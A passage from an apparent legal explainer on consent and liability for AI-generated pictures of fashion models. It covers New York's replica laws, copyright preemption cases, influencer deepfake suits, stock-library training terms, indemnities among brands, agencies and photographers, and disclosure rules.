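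The date is a harder problem because she signed three months before the law took effect. The statute concerns a clause "as it relates to a new performance by digital replication", so she can argue that the relevant date is when Rainbow made the pictures. Rainbow can answer that courts are reluctant to apply new laws to old contracts.

The second law, the Fashion Workers Act, is specific to modelling. It added an article to the state's Labor Law that sets separate duties for model agencies and their clients (New York State Senate, *New York State Fashion Workers Act*). A client must get the model's "clear and conspicuous prior written consent" before creating or using a digital replica of her, and under *N.Y. Lab. Law § 1037* (2024) that consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. Consent worded like this invented example would probably be enough: "The retailer may generate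 up to 40 still pictures of Ms Ortiz in dresses from its spring 2027 collection, standing or walking, for its US website from 1 March to 31 August 2027, for $3,000."

A model's agency cannot give this consent under a general authority to sign for her. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Hiring models in New York*, the state's Labor Department has explained that any earlier power of attorney covering replicas became invalid when the Act took effect. The client has to ask again for a later campaign unless the earlier approval expressly included it. A grant of any and all uses names no purpose, pay or duration, and Davis+Gilbert's *The Future of Fashion* (2025) warns that it does not secure replica rights.

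| | Digital replica contract law | Fashion Workers Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1 January 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| Whom it protects | Anyone who agrees to perform personal or professional services | Models working in New York |
| What the brand needs | A specific description of the use, or a lawyer or union on the other side | The model's own prior consent, with scope, purpose, pay and duration |
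| If the brand lacks it | The replica clause is void | A civil penalty of $3,000, then $5,000 for each later violation, and possibly a lawsuit by the model |

The Act took effect in June 2025, though Inside Retail and Baker's *The First AI Model Lawsuits Are Here, and Photographers Should Pay Attention* both give the date as June 2026. The advertisements Pujols complained about in the spring of 2026 came after the Act took effect, and it covers the use of a replica as well as its creation. Benesch's *Seeing Double* (2025) notes that the position is less clear for replicas that brands had already made by June 2025.

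The penalties are small compared with what a retailer saves by cancelling a shoot, so the prospect of a lawsuit probably matters more. Loeb & Loeb's *New York's Fashion Workers Act* (2025) says brands and advertising agencies are now directly accountable and cannot leave compliance to model agencies or vendors.

### Where retouching stops

Under *N.Y. Lab. Law § 1031* (2024), a digital replica is a "significant" computer-generated or AI-enhanced representation of a model's likeness that "substantially replicates or replaces" the model's appearance or performance. The Act's definition excludes routine edits such as "color correction, minor retouching, or other standard post-production modifications".

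Evening out the light on a cheek is clearly permitted. It is also clear that a picture with a new pose is a replica, because the software has replaced the model's performance. A change of clothes is harder to classify. The pose and face may be the same, but the software has to generate the way the fabric falls and often the body underneath, and wearing the garment is a large part of what a catalogue model is paid to do. I expect most such pictures to count as replicas. A brand could argue that the industry has recoloured garments for years, which is true, but recolouring a dress does not let the brand avoid booking a model.

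A face swap can count as a replica, because the definition includes the body as well as the face and mentions replacing an appearance as well as copying one. So if a brand keeps a model's body and gives it another face, she could argue that the brand needs her consent, even if nobody can recognise her in the picture.

Changes of skin tone are a different kind of hard case for the exclusion. *Nigerian-Australian Model Says AI Lightened His Skin And Eyes* (Michelle, 2026) reports the complaint of Elii Emeghebo, who saw his "white twin" in a Sydney shop window. The New York Act does not apply there, but the comparison is useful. Software may make such a change with the same controls as colour correction, but the result is a different-looking man, and a court that judged edits by their effect would be unlikely to call that minor.

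### When copyright displaces the model's claim

In the United States, a model who can prove that a brand went beyond her consent may still lose, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state rights that are equivalent to copyright. Publicity claims are not normally preempted, because the right of publicity protects the person while copyright protects the picture. But in *Delacruz v. Roc Nation*, a federal court in Los Angeles held on 28 July 2026 that a model's claim was preempted.

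Delacruz, a professional model, was paid to pose for a campaign for the rapper Megan Thee Stallion's Hot Girl Summer swimwear. She alleges that she agreed only to social media use and that Roc Nation, an entertainment company, put her image on billboards. She sued for violation of her right of publicity and for false endorsement. A contract claim, the most obvious one on these facts, was apparently dropped. Tushnet, *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*, a blog post by the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet, explains the court's reasoning.

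The court concluded that Delacruz was objecting to where the company distributed a copyrighted work, not to the use of her likeness. Her whole likeness was contained in that work, and the billboards showed the same photographs, made for the same kind of advertising and for the same swimwear. Her objection would have been to the use of her likeness if the company had taken her face and put it on an unrelated product. Following *Melendez v. Sirius XM* (2022), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, the court also asked whether the company had extracted her likeness so that it appeared independently of the original work, and found that it had not.

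The false endorsement claim failed too. Delacruz argued that the billboards misled viewers because she had meant to endorse the swimwear only to social media users. The court answered that she had endorsed the swimwear by posing, and that nothing in her endorsement limited it to one audience.

Tushnet disagrees with the preemption ruling and would not override a publicity claim in these circumstances. She criticises the court for mixing the Copyright Act's section on equivalent state rights, which she considers a poor fit for such cases, with the general principle that state law gives way where it conflicts with federal law. The court acknowledged that another federal appeals court had ruled the other way in *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005), which allowed a model to sue a cosmetics company that kept using her picture after the agreed period. Those facts are very close to what Delacruz described.

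Oddly, the ruling may protect a brand from a publicity claim when it breaks its agreement by running the real photograph on a billboard. Preemption should help much less when the brand generates a new picture of the same model, because that takes her likeness out of the photograph, which is the issue in *Melendez*. Photographs with only the background changed fall somewhere in between. Rainbow could try the preemption argument in New York by presenting its pictures as altered versions of photographs it had the right to use, but that argument becomes weaker the more strongly Pujols shows that the poses are new.

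*Delacruz* is a California trial court decision and does not bind other courts. Models still have reason to keep the contract claim, because a contract can limit where a photograph appears and, under *Delacruz*, the right of publicity cannot.

### A video posted from the influencer's own account

Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer known as FashionVeggie, was under contract as a paid brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY from May 2024. Casady (2026), in *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company's Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post*, reports that she has 400,000 followers and presents herself to them as a family-friendly mother of three. On 9 June 2026 she sued EBY in federal court in San Francisco. She alleges that the company used AI to alter a promotional video she had supplied so that her breasts showed through a sheer bra.

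The posting arrangement made it worse. The influencer had let the brand publish directly through her account, a practice called whitelisting, so her followers saw the video as if she had posted it herself, according to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to "Alter" Influencer Content?* (2026). Permission to publish through someone's account is different from permission to decide what she appears to be showing her followers. A contract that lets a brand publish this way without limiting how it can change what she appears to show leaves a gap.

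Hoodline's *Dallas Influencer Says Lingerie Brand's AI Edit Left Her Exposed* (2026), an AI-assisted local report that draws on Bloomberg Law, says that the influencer kept ownership of her content and that the contract allowed one round of reasonable edits. If so, her position is stronger than Pujols's in two ways. Her contract allows only reasonable edits, whereas Rainbow's clause has no limit. She can also sue for copyright infringement because she owns the video, so copyright law, which defeated Delacruz, works in her favor.

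She also relies on California's statute against sexual deepfakes. Under the statute, consent counts only if it is given in a signed, plain-language agreement that describes the sexual material in general terms, so an ordinary editing clause could not provide it. Her other claims include breach of contract, defamation, invasion of privacy and violation of her right of publicity. She wants damages and an order that EBY delete every copy. All of this comes from her complaint, which no court has tested yet.

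### What brands ask for, and what models see

The people who signed the releases in these cases could at least see the wording, but models whose agencies sign for them often don't. For *Fashion's Data Doubles*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and Cornell University's Worker Institute, Mateescu, West and Pinto (2025) interviewed 21 models about AI in their work. Some brands used AI tools, or collected body scans and measurements, under contracts with no terms on AI. Some models felt pressured to give up rights in their likeness "in perpetuity". One said that the more she spoke up, the less work she got.

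Twenty-one interviews can show how such things happen but not how often. The researchers also worked with the Model Alliance, the advocacy group behind the Fashion Workers Act, so people with grievances may be more common among their interviewees than in the trade overall. Their account does fit the unsigned contracts that Reuters reviewed, which, besides the face swaps and unpaid clones, included language broad enough to let a brand use AI more or less as it liked. But the agency directors Reuters interviewed had their own reasons to resist such terms.

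If a model signed those terms for a job in New York, the two consent laws would apply to much of what she signed. A blanket AI clause does not specify a scope. Swapping her face requires her consent if it falls within the definition of a replica. An unpaid clone is less simple, because the Act requires the consent to state a rate of pay but section 1037 sets no minimum rate for a replica, so a brand might try to state a rate of zero.

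Brands have a financial reason to argue that a model's earlier consent covers AI pictures. Suppose a model earns $1,500 for a day in which she wears 30 outfits, or $50 an outfit. If the brand then uses that day's pictures to generate 300 more outfits without paying her, it gets the equivalent of ten more days' work, and her fee falls to $1,500 ÷ 330, or about $4.50 an outfit. Foley & Lardner advises clients to set a separate price for AI uses so that nobody can assume the day rate includes them, and suggests that models ask for approval rights, audit rights and a takedown clause. These terms are sensible, but the models who most need them have the least power to get them. Adot Gak, a London model who has appeared on the cover of Harper's Bazaar, told Reuters that jobs would soon shrink in e-commerce, which she called "our bread and butter".

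In Britain, more than 2,300 models have backed the petition "My face is my own", started by the British Fashion Model Agents Association. The models declare that they have not given permission for any AI use of their likeness, and they ask the government for a law requiring express consent, according to ContentGrip's *UK models call out AI image misuse in fashion*. The declaration cannot cancel a release a model has already signed, and some of the 2,300 have probably signed wording as broad as Rainbow's without reading it. But it may still be useful, because a brand that knew of the petition would find it harder to say it had assumed a model didn't mind.

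German courts tend to interpret consent to a portrait by its purpose, so permission for a catalogue does not automatically cover other uses. This would help Melanie Kieback if the unnamed brand, or someone it bought pictures from, relied on a release from her 2023 photographs. A judge would ask what that shoot was for, and its purpose is unlikely to have included an AI-generated campaign for another company.

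### Replicas by agreement

A brand can also ask models for consent before making AI pictures of them. H&M announced in March 2025 that it would make AI replicas of 30 models, and it began using them that summer. It told the trade publication Business of Fashion that the models would own the rights to their replicas, could license them to other brands, including competitors, and would be paid when a brand used them. One promotional picture showed the South Sudanese model Yar Aguer beside her replica, with a line about being "in New York and Tokyo on the same day". Valentino and Vans also got explicit consent from the models in a joint AI campaign, according to ContentGrip.

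The terms H&M describes are much better than anything in the contracts Reuters saw, but the description is H&M's own and the agreements are not public. Aguer already had the right in her likeness, so what she newly "owns" is a set of files, perhaps a scan and a fine-tuned generator, presumably stored on the computers of H&M or its supplier. Owning them is worth most if she can take them to another client or have them deleted, and little if she can only refuse their use while someone else holds the only copy.

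The interview study is a reason for caution about how far such deals will spread. Most interviewees who had a replica could not use it to their advantage because of opaque terms, low pay or a lack of bookings. One interviewee, who had a high-profile agency and an agent she trusted as a friend, did get work with major brands through her replica. The researchers also heard of casting calls for body scans that paid very little, and of agencies with an incentive to accept them to meet short-term targets.

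### Consent to training

Training an image generator on a model's pictures is a separate act from publishing a generated picture of her. Nobody sees her face during training, and a generator trained on billions of pictures may never reproduce it. A brand that fine-tunes a generator on her photographs, however, wants it to reproduce her face. A release should therefore treat the two kinds of training differently. Baker notes that many licences predate commercial image generators and do not address whether pictures may be used as source material for synthetic content or in training datasets.

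A developer would say that a release "for any purpose" covers AI training because training is a use of the pictures. The model who signed it could reply that the phrase referred to publishing pictures, and that nobody signing in 2015 could have imagined anything else. The New York portrait statute may not help her either way, since it forbids uses for advertising or trade and was written for pictures that the public sees. If the training involves measuring her face, she may do better under privacy law. Illinois, for example, requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry.

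Stock libraries are where most of this consent is supposed to have come from, and they have settled the question mainly with the photographer:

| Library | Who is paid for training | Can the contributor refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adobe Stock | Contributors, through a bonus first paid in September 2023, based on how many pictures they had in the library and how often customers licensed them | No; Adobe relied on the existing contributor agreement |
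| Shutterstock | Contributors, through a fund announced in October 2022 that shares out income from training deals and its own generator | Yes, for future datasets |
| Getty Images | Contributors, through a share of the income from the generator it launched in September 2023 | Getty bars its customers from training on its pictures, and trained its own generator on its licensed library |

These arrangements date from the libraries' first generators, and a library can revise its contributor terms, so a photographer has to check the current version. Shutterstock lets contributors opt out of training, while Adobe treated training as part of what contributors had already agreed to. Some Adobe contributors told VentureBeat in 2023 that nobody had asked them.

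The table doesn't include the people in the pictures. A stock model usually gets a single fee or free prints from the photographer and signs away any claim to more. When a library pays for training, the money goes to the contributor's account, and no library's scheme requires the contributor to share it with the model. The opt-out is also tied to the contributor's account. A photographer can withdraw 5,000 pictures from Shutterstock's training deals with a single setting, but a woman who appears in 200 of them has no account in which to change it.

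In March 2022, Getty introduced a new model release, developed with the trade association for picture libraries. Models who sign it agree that their biometric data may be used in machine learning. The new release does nothing for the much larger number of people in older pictures, whose releases Getty already had on file.

Portfolio sites follow the same pattern. DeviantArt launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first required users to opt out if they did not want outside developers to train on their work. After protests, it reversed the default. A month after the launch, ArtStation began letting users mark their work as off limits to AI developers. On both sites, whoever uploaded the picture controls the setting. A model whose test shots are on a photographer's page would have to ask the photographer to change it, and a developer that had already copied the pictures would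 not notice the change.

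## What the advertiser, the agency and the photographer answer for

A model release binds only the people who signed it. If the release does not cover an AI-generated picture, the model has to decide whom to make a claim against, and several businesses have usually handled the picture by then.

Suppose a New York raincoat brand hires an agency for its autumn campaign, and the agency hires a freelance photographer. Two years ago he shot a knitwear catalogue with a model called Mira. Instead of booking her again, he uploads three of the old pictures to an image generator and delivers a new picture, in which Mira walks through the rain in a yellow coat. Neither he, the agency nor the brand asks Mira for permission. The agency approves the picture, and the brand puts it on its website, sends it to six shops that stock the coat, and rents a billboard for it.

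Mira is not a party to the contracts between these businesses, so a clause making the photographer responsible for permissions cannot stop her from suing the brand. The contracts only determine how the businesses divide the loss.

### What the brand had to know

In New York, the brand owes Mira compensation even if it honestly believed that she had agreed. Section 50 of the state's Civil Rights Law, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Right of privacy*, makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" in advertising without written consent. Mira would sue under the companion section 51. "Likeness" is a newer term than "name", "portrait" and "picture", and it should help someone like Jana, the physiotherapist with a double in a shoe advertisement, because a generated face is easier to call a likeness than a portrait.

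The main ruling on knowledge is *Welch v. Mr. Christmas* (1982). An actor received $1,000 for a year's use of a television commercial, and the manufacturer, which made artificial Christmas trees, later paid for a second year. In March 1975 the actors' union warned the company that its permission had run out, but the commercial aired in Rochester that autumn for a local distributor. The company objected that it had not arranged the broadcast. Judge Meyer, writing for New York's highest court, held that a plaintiff need not show knowledge to get compensation or an order to stop. The company was responsible for what the distributor did because it had encouraged its distributors to use the commercial as much as possible and never tried to get the copies back.

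The jury awarded the actor $1,000 in compensation and $25,000 in exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the exemplary damages to $15,000. Exemplary damages require knowing use, but not malice.

*Welch* also settled that expired consent is no defence, which matters to Francheska Pujols if her permission ran out before Rainbow used its AI pictures. The raincoat brand may have to answer for all six shops if it distributes Mira's picture to them and never recalls it.

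California's statute is more lenient toward advertisers. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344* page, it covers anyone who "knowingly uses" another person's likeness to sell something. A brand that believed the woman in the raincoat was invented has a good defence until Mira's letter arrives, but loses most of it if it keeps the picture online afterwards. California's common-law claim is stricter in one respect, because an appeal court in the state held in 1955 that a mistake does not excuse an invasion of privacy. However, the rulings on imitations, such as Bette Midler's case, concerned deliberate copying, so a brand with a chance lookalike is probably safer in California than in New York.

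Under section 3344, Mira can recover $750 or her actual loss, whichever is greater, plus the brand's profit from using her likeness. She has to prove only the revenue, and the brand has to prove its costs. Suppose she lost a $3,000 fee and the court attributes $20,000 of coat sales to the picture. If the brand proves $14,000 of costs, she gets 3,000 + 6,000 = $9,000. If it can't prove any costs, she gets 3,000 + 20,000 = $23,000. Attributing sales to the picture is the hard part, because most people buy a raincoat for the coat rather than for the person in the ad. The court can also add punitive damages, and if it orders the brand to remove the picture, the brand normally has two business days to comply.

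The winner recovers legal fees, which can easily exceed the rest of the award. This makes it easier for a model with modest damages to find a lawyer, but she has to pay the brand's legal fees if she loses.

### Fault in Germany and China

A German court can order an advertiser to stop using a person's face without finding anyone at fault. Damages require intent or negligence. Even without fault, the court can make whoever used the face pay what a licence would have cost, because they saved that money at the person's expense. Lawyers call this unjust enrichment.

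Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, used this rule against a YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the YouTuber had wanted a "heroic sounding voice" for two videos criticising the German government, and several commenters recognised Lehmann. According to IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025), the YouTuber argued that buying the AI voice gave him the right to use it. In August 2025 LG Berlin II (2025), one of Berlin's regional courts, ordered him to pay €4,000 plus €1,155.80 and interest. Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court* describes the €4,000 as a licence fee under the rules on unjust enrichment. It also mentions an order to cease and desist, but the judgment's list of orders includes only payments.

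A brand that buys a generated face from a supplier is in much the same position as the YouTuber. The analogy is weaker if few people would recognise the model, because Lehmann's voice was famous and a licence for it had an obvious price.

Chinese courts also decide who must stop and apologise separately from who must pay. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates eight cases that the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025 as examples for other courts, not as binding precedents. In one, a voice actor named Yin made a recording for a culture company, which owned the copyright in it. The company gave the recording to a software firm, which used it to build a text-to-speech voice. The voice then reached a well-known app through a reseller and a cloud platform, and Yin sued all five businesses.

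The culture company and the software firm had to pay Yin. The other three did not, because they were not at fault. The app's operator had bought the voice under an ordinary contract and used it unaltered, but both it and the software firm had to apologise to Yin in writing. If a court treated faces the same way, the raincoat brand could avoid damages by showing that it had no reason to suspect a problem, but it could still have to apologise to Mira.

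| | Order to stop | Compensation | If the advertiser knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, section 51 | Knowledge irrelevant | Knowledge irrelevant | The jury may add exemplary damages |
| California, section 3344 | Only against knowing use | Only for knowing use | Punitive damages possible |
| Germany | Fault irrelevant | Damages need fault; a licence fee does not | Money for distress, if the injury is serious |
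| China | Fault irrelevant | Needs fault | The court weighs how serious the fault was |

### "The generator did it" and "we did not know her"

Life8, the Taiwanese clothing brand, first told its critics that AI had generated the picture from instructions. A New York federal court rejected a similar excuse in October 2025, in a case involving a simpler tool. Oasis Energy, a drinks company, had altered a picture from the "Dude With Sign" series, in which Seth Phillips holds up a cardboard sign with a message on it, and used it in two social media posts. The company pointed out that the website ImgFlip lets anyone write new words on that picture. According to *Using a Meme in Your Advertising?* on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge replied that ImgFlip's own terms required users to get permission from the owners, and that a tool that allows the editing only gives a copyright owner a second party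 to sue.

The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, and Oasis itself had chosen the picture of Phillips. No court seems to have decided whether an advertiser can avoid liability by blaming the generator when the advertiser typed only a general description, such as "friendly woman with freckles", and got a real person's face. That argument looks weakest where a person selected the output from several candidates, as people in advertising nearly always do.

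A brand may also argue that it did not know the woman. In New York, ignorance does not excuse using someone's picture, but it supports the argument that the picture shows no real person, provided that nobody at the agency or the photographer's studio had heard of Jana either and no file of hers went into the generator. If the photographer uploaded Mira's pictures, the brand cannot make that argument, because the uploaded pictures determine whom the generated picture shows.

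### Advertisers and the people they hire

The Beijing court's example for advertisers is the case of Li, who is well known in education and childcare. A live streamer promoted a company's books on family education with videos of her lectures and an AI voice that closely resembled hers. Li sued the company. It had not made the video, but the court held it jointly and severally liable with the streamer, so she could collect the whole sum from either.

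The court held the company liable because it had commissioned the promotion and shared in the proceeds, and the platform's rules allowed it to review the streamer's videos. Li also appeared so extensively in this one that the company should have foreseen the risk and checked whether she had agreed. The company had to apologise and pay her losses and reasonable expenses. The court added that merchants cannot excuse themselves by saying they took no part in the production.

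The third reason limits how far the ruling reaches. A bookseller who sees a famous educator praising its books has an obvious reason to question the endorsement. A raincoat brand that receives a picture of an unfamiliar woman has much less reason to question it, unless the brand knows that the agency is saving money by using generated people, in which case it has reason to question every picture.

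American courts have sometimes blamed the agency more than the advertiser. After Midler's appeal succeeded, Judge Wallace Tashima dismissed her claim against Ford for lack of evidence but let her claim against its agency, Young & Rubicam, continue (Los Angeles Times, *Bette Midler Loses Ford Sound-Alike Lawsuit*, 1989). The jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency.

The singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in commercials, won a judgment against both the advertiser and the agency. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke hired an imitator with a near-perfect version of his gravelly voice for a radio spot for Frito-Lay's Doritos. Judge Boochever (1992), in *Tom Waits, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Frito-lay, Inc*, set out who knew what. The commercial's musical director had warned the imitator that he might sound too much like Waits to get the job. The agency's producer was worried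 enough to record a second version with another singer. On the day of release, an agency executive spoke to a lawyer for ten minutes, but told him only that the music had the same "feeling". The executive then offered Frito-Lay both versions, mentioned the legal risk, recommended the imitation, and promised that the agency would cover any lawsuit, and Frito-Lay chose the imitation.

The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the use of his voice, including $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and the value of future endorsements. It added punitive damages of $1.5 million against the agency and $500,000 against Frito-Lay. It also awarded $100,000 for false endorsement, which the appeal court removed because it duplicated the other compensation.

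The second version is especially relevant to image generators because making another face costs almost nothing. An agency that notices a resemblance and publishes the picture anyway will struggle to argue that it had no choice. Mira's lawyer would first ask for the emails in which someone remarks on the resemblance.

### Why copyright does not give the photographer the face

New York's statute gives photographers some protection. Under section 51, quoted in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages* (2024), nobody breaks the law merely by selling a picture to a user for a lawful purpose. A photographer may also show samples of his work at his establishment until the person shown objects in writing. If Mira's photographer had only sold the knitwear pictures to a client with her permission, he would face little risk of liability. But he made the raincoat picture for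 an advertisement she had not agreed to, and the exception covers only lawful uses.

His copyright in the old pictures does not affect Mira's right in her likeness. Copyright includes the right to adapt the pictures, but that is a right to stop other people from adapting them. The Beijing court applied the same reasoning to Yin's recording. The culture company owned the copyright, but it had no right to let another firm use his voice for AI, and the contract in which it purported to give that permission had no legal basis.

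In the United States the photographer has a better argument, that federal copyright law displaces the model's state claim. In *Maloney v. T3Media*, two former student athletes sued a company that sold downloads of college sports photographs. The Ninth Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Rules on Copyright Preemption of Right-of-Publicity Claims* (2017) summarises the rule as covering a likeness in a copyrighted picture when the seller distributes the picture itself for personal use. The July 2026 ruling against Delacruz, the swimwear model, extended this reasoning to an advertisement.

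*Timed Out v. Youabian*, a California appeal ruling, points the other way. A business had used photographs of models to promote itself, and the court let the models' claims proceed because they objected to the promotional use of their likenesses, not to the publication of the photographs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Court of Appeal Rules Models’ Right of Publicity Claims Assignable* (2014) quotes a passage in which the court relied on Melville Nimmer's copyright treatise, which treats a person's identity as something other than an author's writing.

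These rulings are hard to reconcile for old photographs, but a generated picture is an easier case. The court in *Delacruz* also cited Nimmer's view that a model should not be able to suppress "the very copyrighted work to which she had earlier voluntarily contributed", as Tushnet quotes it. Mira contributed to the knitwear pictures but not to the generated one in the rain. The photographer may not own a copyright in that picture, because a federal appeals court has confirmed, as Foley & Lardner notes, that purely AI-generated works without a human author have none. His argument would then rest on a copyright that doesn't cover the picture in dispute.

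### Taylor v. Nelson

Copyright and likeness can conflict even without AI, as in a current dispute between Amy Taylor, who sings in the Australian punk band Amyl and the Sniffers, and Jamie Nelson, a Los Angeles photographer. Nelson offered to photograph Taylor for the July 2025 issue of *Vogue Portugal*. Taylor was not paid, and Nelson covered the production costs. Taylor says they agreed that the pictures would appear only in the magazine. According to *In Vogue, Amyl and the Sniffers* (Go, 2026), the band had turned down an earlier shoot because it didn't want Nelson selling prints.

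In September 2025 Nelson proposed to sell some of the pictures as "fine art prints". Taylor's manager refused, and Taylor then found the prints on sale on Nelson's website. Nelson later offered a booklet that also included unpublished pictures. Nelson maintains that she owns the copyright and may sell her work. In December 2025 Taylor sued in a federal court in California for false endorsement and violation of her right of publicity.

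Judge George Wu rejected Nelson's attempt to end the case early under a California law that protects free speech from abusive lawsuits, but he ruled against Taylor on false endorsement. Jenkins's *Champagne problems?* (2026) explains that the judge treated the photographs as expressive works, which get more protection than ordinary advertising, and found that nothing in them explicitly misled buyers. Blunt's *Court Splits Key Rulings In Amyl And The Sniffers Photo Dispute* reports that the tentative ruling dismissed the state claims but let Taylor bring them elsewhere, while Jenkins reports that the judge allowed her to amend them. Go reports that the judge dismissed the suit on 4 May 2026 but left an opportunity to correct it. Mediation failed, and Nelson has filed copyright counterclaims against Taylor and the band. Capture's *Update to court battle*, which consists mostly of Nelson's press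 release, mentions a further hearing on 4 June.

The court has not decided whether Nelson's copyright defeats Taylor's right in her likeness, and the case involves no AI-generated pictures. Jenkins writes that a photographer could "perhaps" defend AI pictures as expressive works too. That seems right for art, so if Nelson generated new portraits of Taylor and sold them as prints, she could make the same argument. The argument doesn't help the raincoat advertisement, because its purpose is to sell coats.

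The singer would have fewer claims at home. Go points out that Australia has no right of publicity, so she would have to rely on her contract, on consumer law against misleading conduct, or on passing off, a claim against sellers who falsely suggest a connection with someone. The lack of a publicity right also affects Elii Emeghebo, who found his altered picture in a Sydney shop window, and helps explain why he complained to a human rights body.

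### Who finally pays

Suppose Mira wins $60,000 against the brand, the agency and the photographer jointly, and collects it from the brand, which has the most money. The brand has also spent $40,000 on lawyers and the agency has spent $20,000, while the photographer represents himself. The three defendants' combined loss is $120,000.

The agency's contract with the brand included an indemnity, a promise to cover the brand's legal losses, and the photographer's contract gave the agency one too. If both promises hold, the brand claims its $100,000 loss from the agency. The agency adds its own $20,000 loss and claims $120,000 from the photographer, who perhaps earned $2,500 for the job.

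| Situation | Brand bears | Agency bears | Photographer bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone can pay | $0 | $0 | $120,000 |
| The photographer has only $15,000 | $0 | $105,000 | $15,000 |
| The photographer has only $15,000, and the agency's promise to the brand stops at $50,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | $15,000 |
| The photographer has nothing, and the agency is bankrupt | $100,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

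Mira gets her $60,000 in every row, because the brand owes her the whole sum. If the photographer alone were liable to her, she would get $15,000 in the second row and nothing in the last. Under joint liability, the businesses that chose the freelancer bear the risk that he can't pay.

An indemnity can also be evidence against the company it protects. In *Waits*, the agency's promise to cover a lawsuit helped prove that Frito-Lay had understood the risk and gone ahead regardless, which supported the punitive damages against it. A promise made in a meeting about a particular voice or face would probably show the same thing, but a general clause in a standard contract would not.

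The two companies may not have paid the singer themselves. Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads* (1993) reported that the agency's insurer would pay the $2.5 million. An agency today should check its policy before relying on that, because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from general liability cover. States also differ on whether insurance may cover punitive damages. The photographer could try to pass his loss on to the company that supplies the image generator, but its terms may instead require him to indemnify the company, as ImgFlip's terms required of its users.

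Many of these cases never reach a judgment. Shortly before a trial, a North Carolina strip club agreed to pay $340,000 to a group of models, including Carmen Electra, over pictures in its advertisements, according to Law360's *Carmen Electra, Models Get $340K In Strip Club Images Fight*. Each model's share may be much smaller.

### Labels

New York now requires a disclosure when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer. According to Foley & Lardner, the governor signed the law on 11 December 2025 and it took effect on 9 June 2026. An advertiser who actually knew that the performer was synthetic faces a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law covers only generated people whom viewers cannot recognise as any identifiable real performer, so it does not cover a picture of Mira that people recognise. For that, the brand needs her written consent instead.

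The European rule is almost the reverse. Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure of a deepfake by the time people first see the picture, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Because the Act defines a deepfake by resemblance, Mira's picture needs a label in Europe, while a picture of a wholly invented woman may not, unless the coat or the street behind her resembles a real one closely enough to meet the definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving the makers of existing generators until February 2027 to meet a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can read. The proposal did not postpone the advertiser's duty.

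Britain has no general rule requiring AI-generated advertisements to be labelled. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's regulator, applies its ordinary code however the picture was made. Under its guidance, the first question is whether viewers are likely to be misled if the advertiser doesn't disclose the use of AI, and the second is whether disclosure would clear up the problem or merely contradict the advertisement. Advertisers are also urged in the code to get written permission before they portray members of the public. The regulator can have an advertisement withdrawn, but it cannot award Mira money.

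A label cannot replace consent. It shows shoppers that no camera took the picture, but Mira's complaint is that the brand is using her face to sell a coat without her agreement. A label can help the brand against a claim of false endorsement, since shoppers who know that a picture is artificial are less likely to think that she chose the coat. It is almost no help against her New York claim. In Jana's case a label could even make things worse, because her friends would wonder why somebody had made an artificial version of her.

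Advertisers have a commercial reason to keep AI labels small. In a 2025 working paper, Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri and two colleagues compared human-designed advertisements with ones that a generator had altered or made from scratch. Those made from scratch performed best, with up to 19% more clicks in a field test, while the altered ones did no better than the human-designed ones. Telling people that AI was involved reduced an advertisement's effectiveness by about 31.5%. The researchers did not test whether viewers who had seen a label still thought the person pictured had agreed to appear, though that finding would be more useful to a court.

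### Checks before publication

The easiest check is to ask for the working files. If the agency's contract requires the photographer to deliver the prompt, every reference image and the name of the generator with the finished picture, someone at the agency will see three photographs of Mira in the folder and can ask for her consent. Foley & Lardner reports that brands are starting to ask suppliers how their tools were trained and whether the tools support watermarks. Gibson treats overseeing AI vendors as part of clearing a picture for use. Questions about training and watermarks are worth asking, but a photographer can answer them truthfully without mentioning what he uploaded.

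| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and reference images on file | A person whose picture someone uploaded or named | Chance, memorisation, and a supplier who leaves a file out |
| Ordinary reverse image search | A known photograph with the same pose, clothes or background | A real face in a wholly new scene |
| Face search across the web | Strangers with pictures online | People with few pictures online; it also returns many chance matches |
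| Similarity test against the brand's own archive | Models from the brand's earlier shoots | Everyone else, and copied tattoos or moles |
| Provenance data | Which tool made or edited the file | Whose face it is, and files that have lost the data |

Provenance data is a signed record inside the picture file. Under the best-known standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program can add an entry each time it creates or changes a picture, so software can detect later tampering. Taking a screenshot discards the record, and many websites remove it when they resize a picture. An intact record would show that the photographer used a generator, which the agency presumably already knew, but it would not normally identify Mira.

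A similarity test compares the face embedding of the new picture with those of people the brand has worked with. It would have been a sensible precaution for Huffer, the New Zealand brand whose picture seemed to blend two of its former models. If the brand sets a strict threshold for a match, the test misses blends, but a loose threshold also flags strangers who merely look alike, as the calculation of chance matches showed. A person then has to look at each flagged pair.

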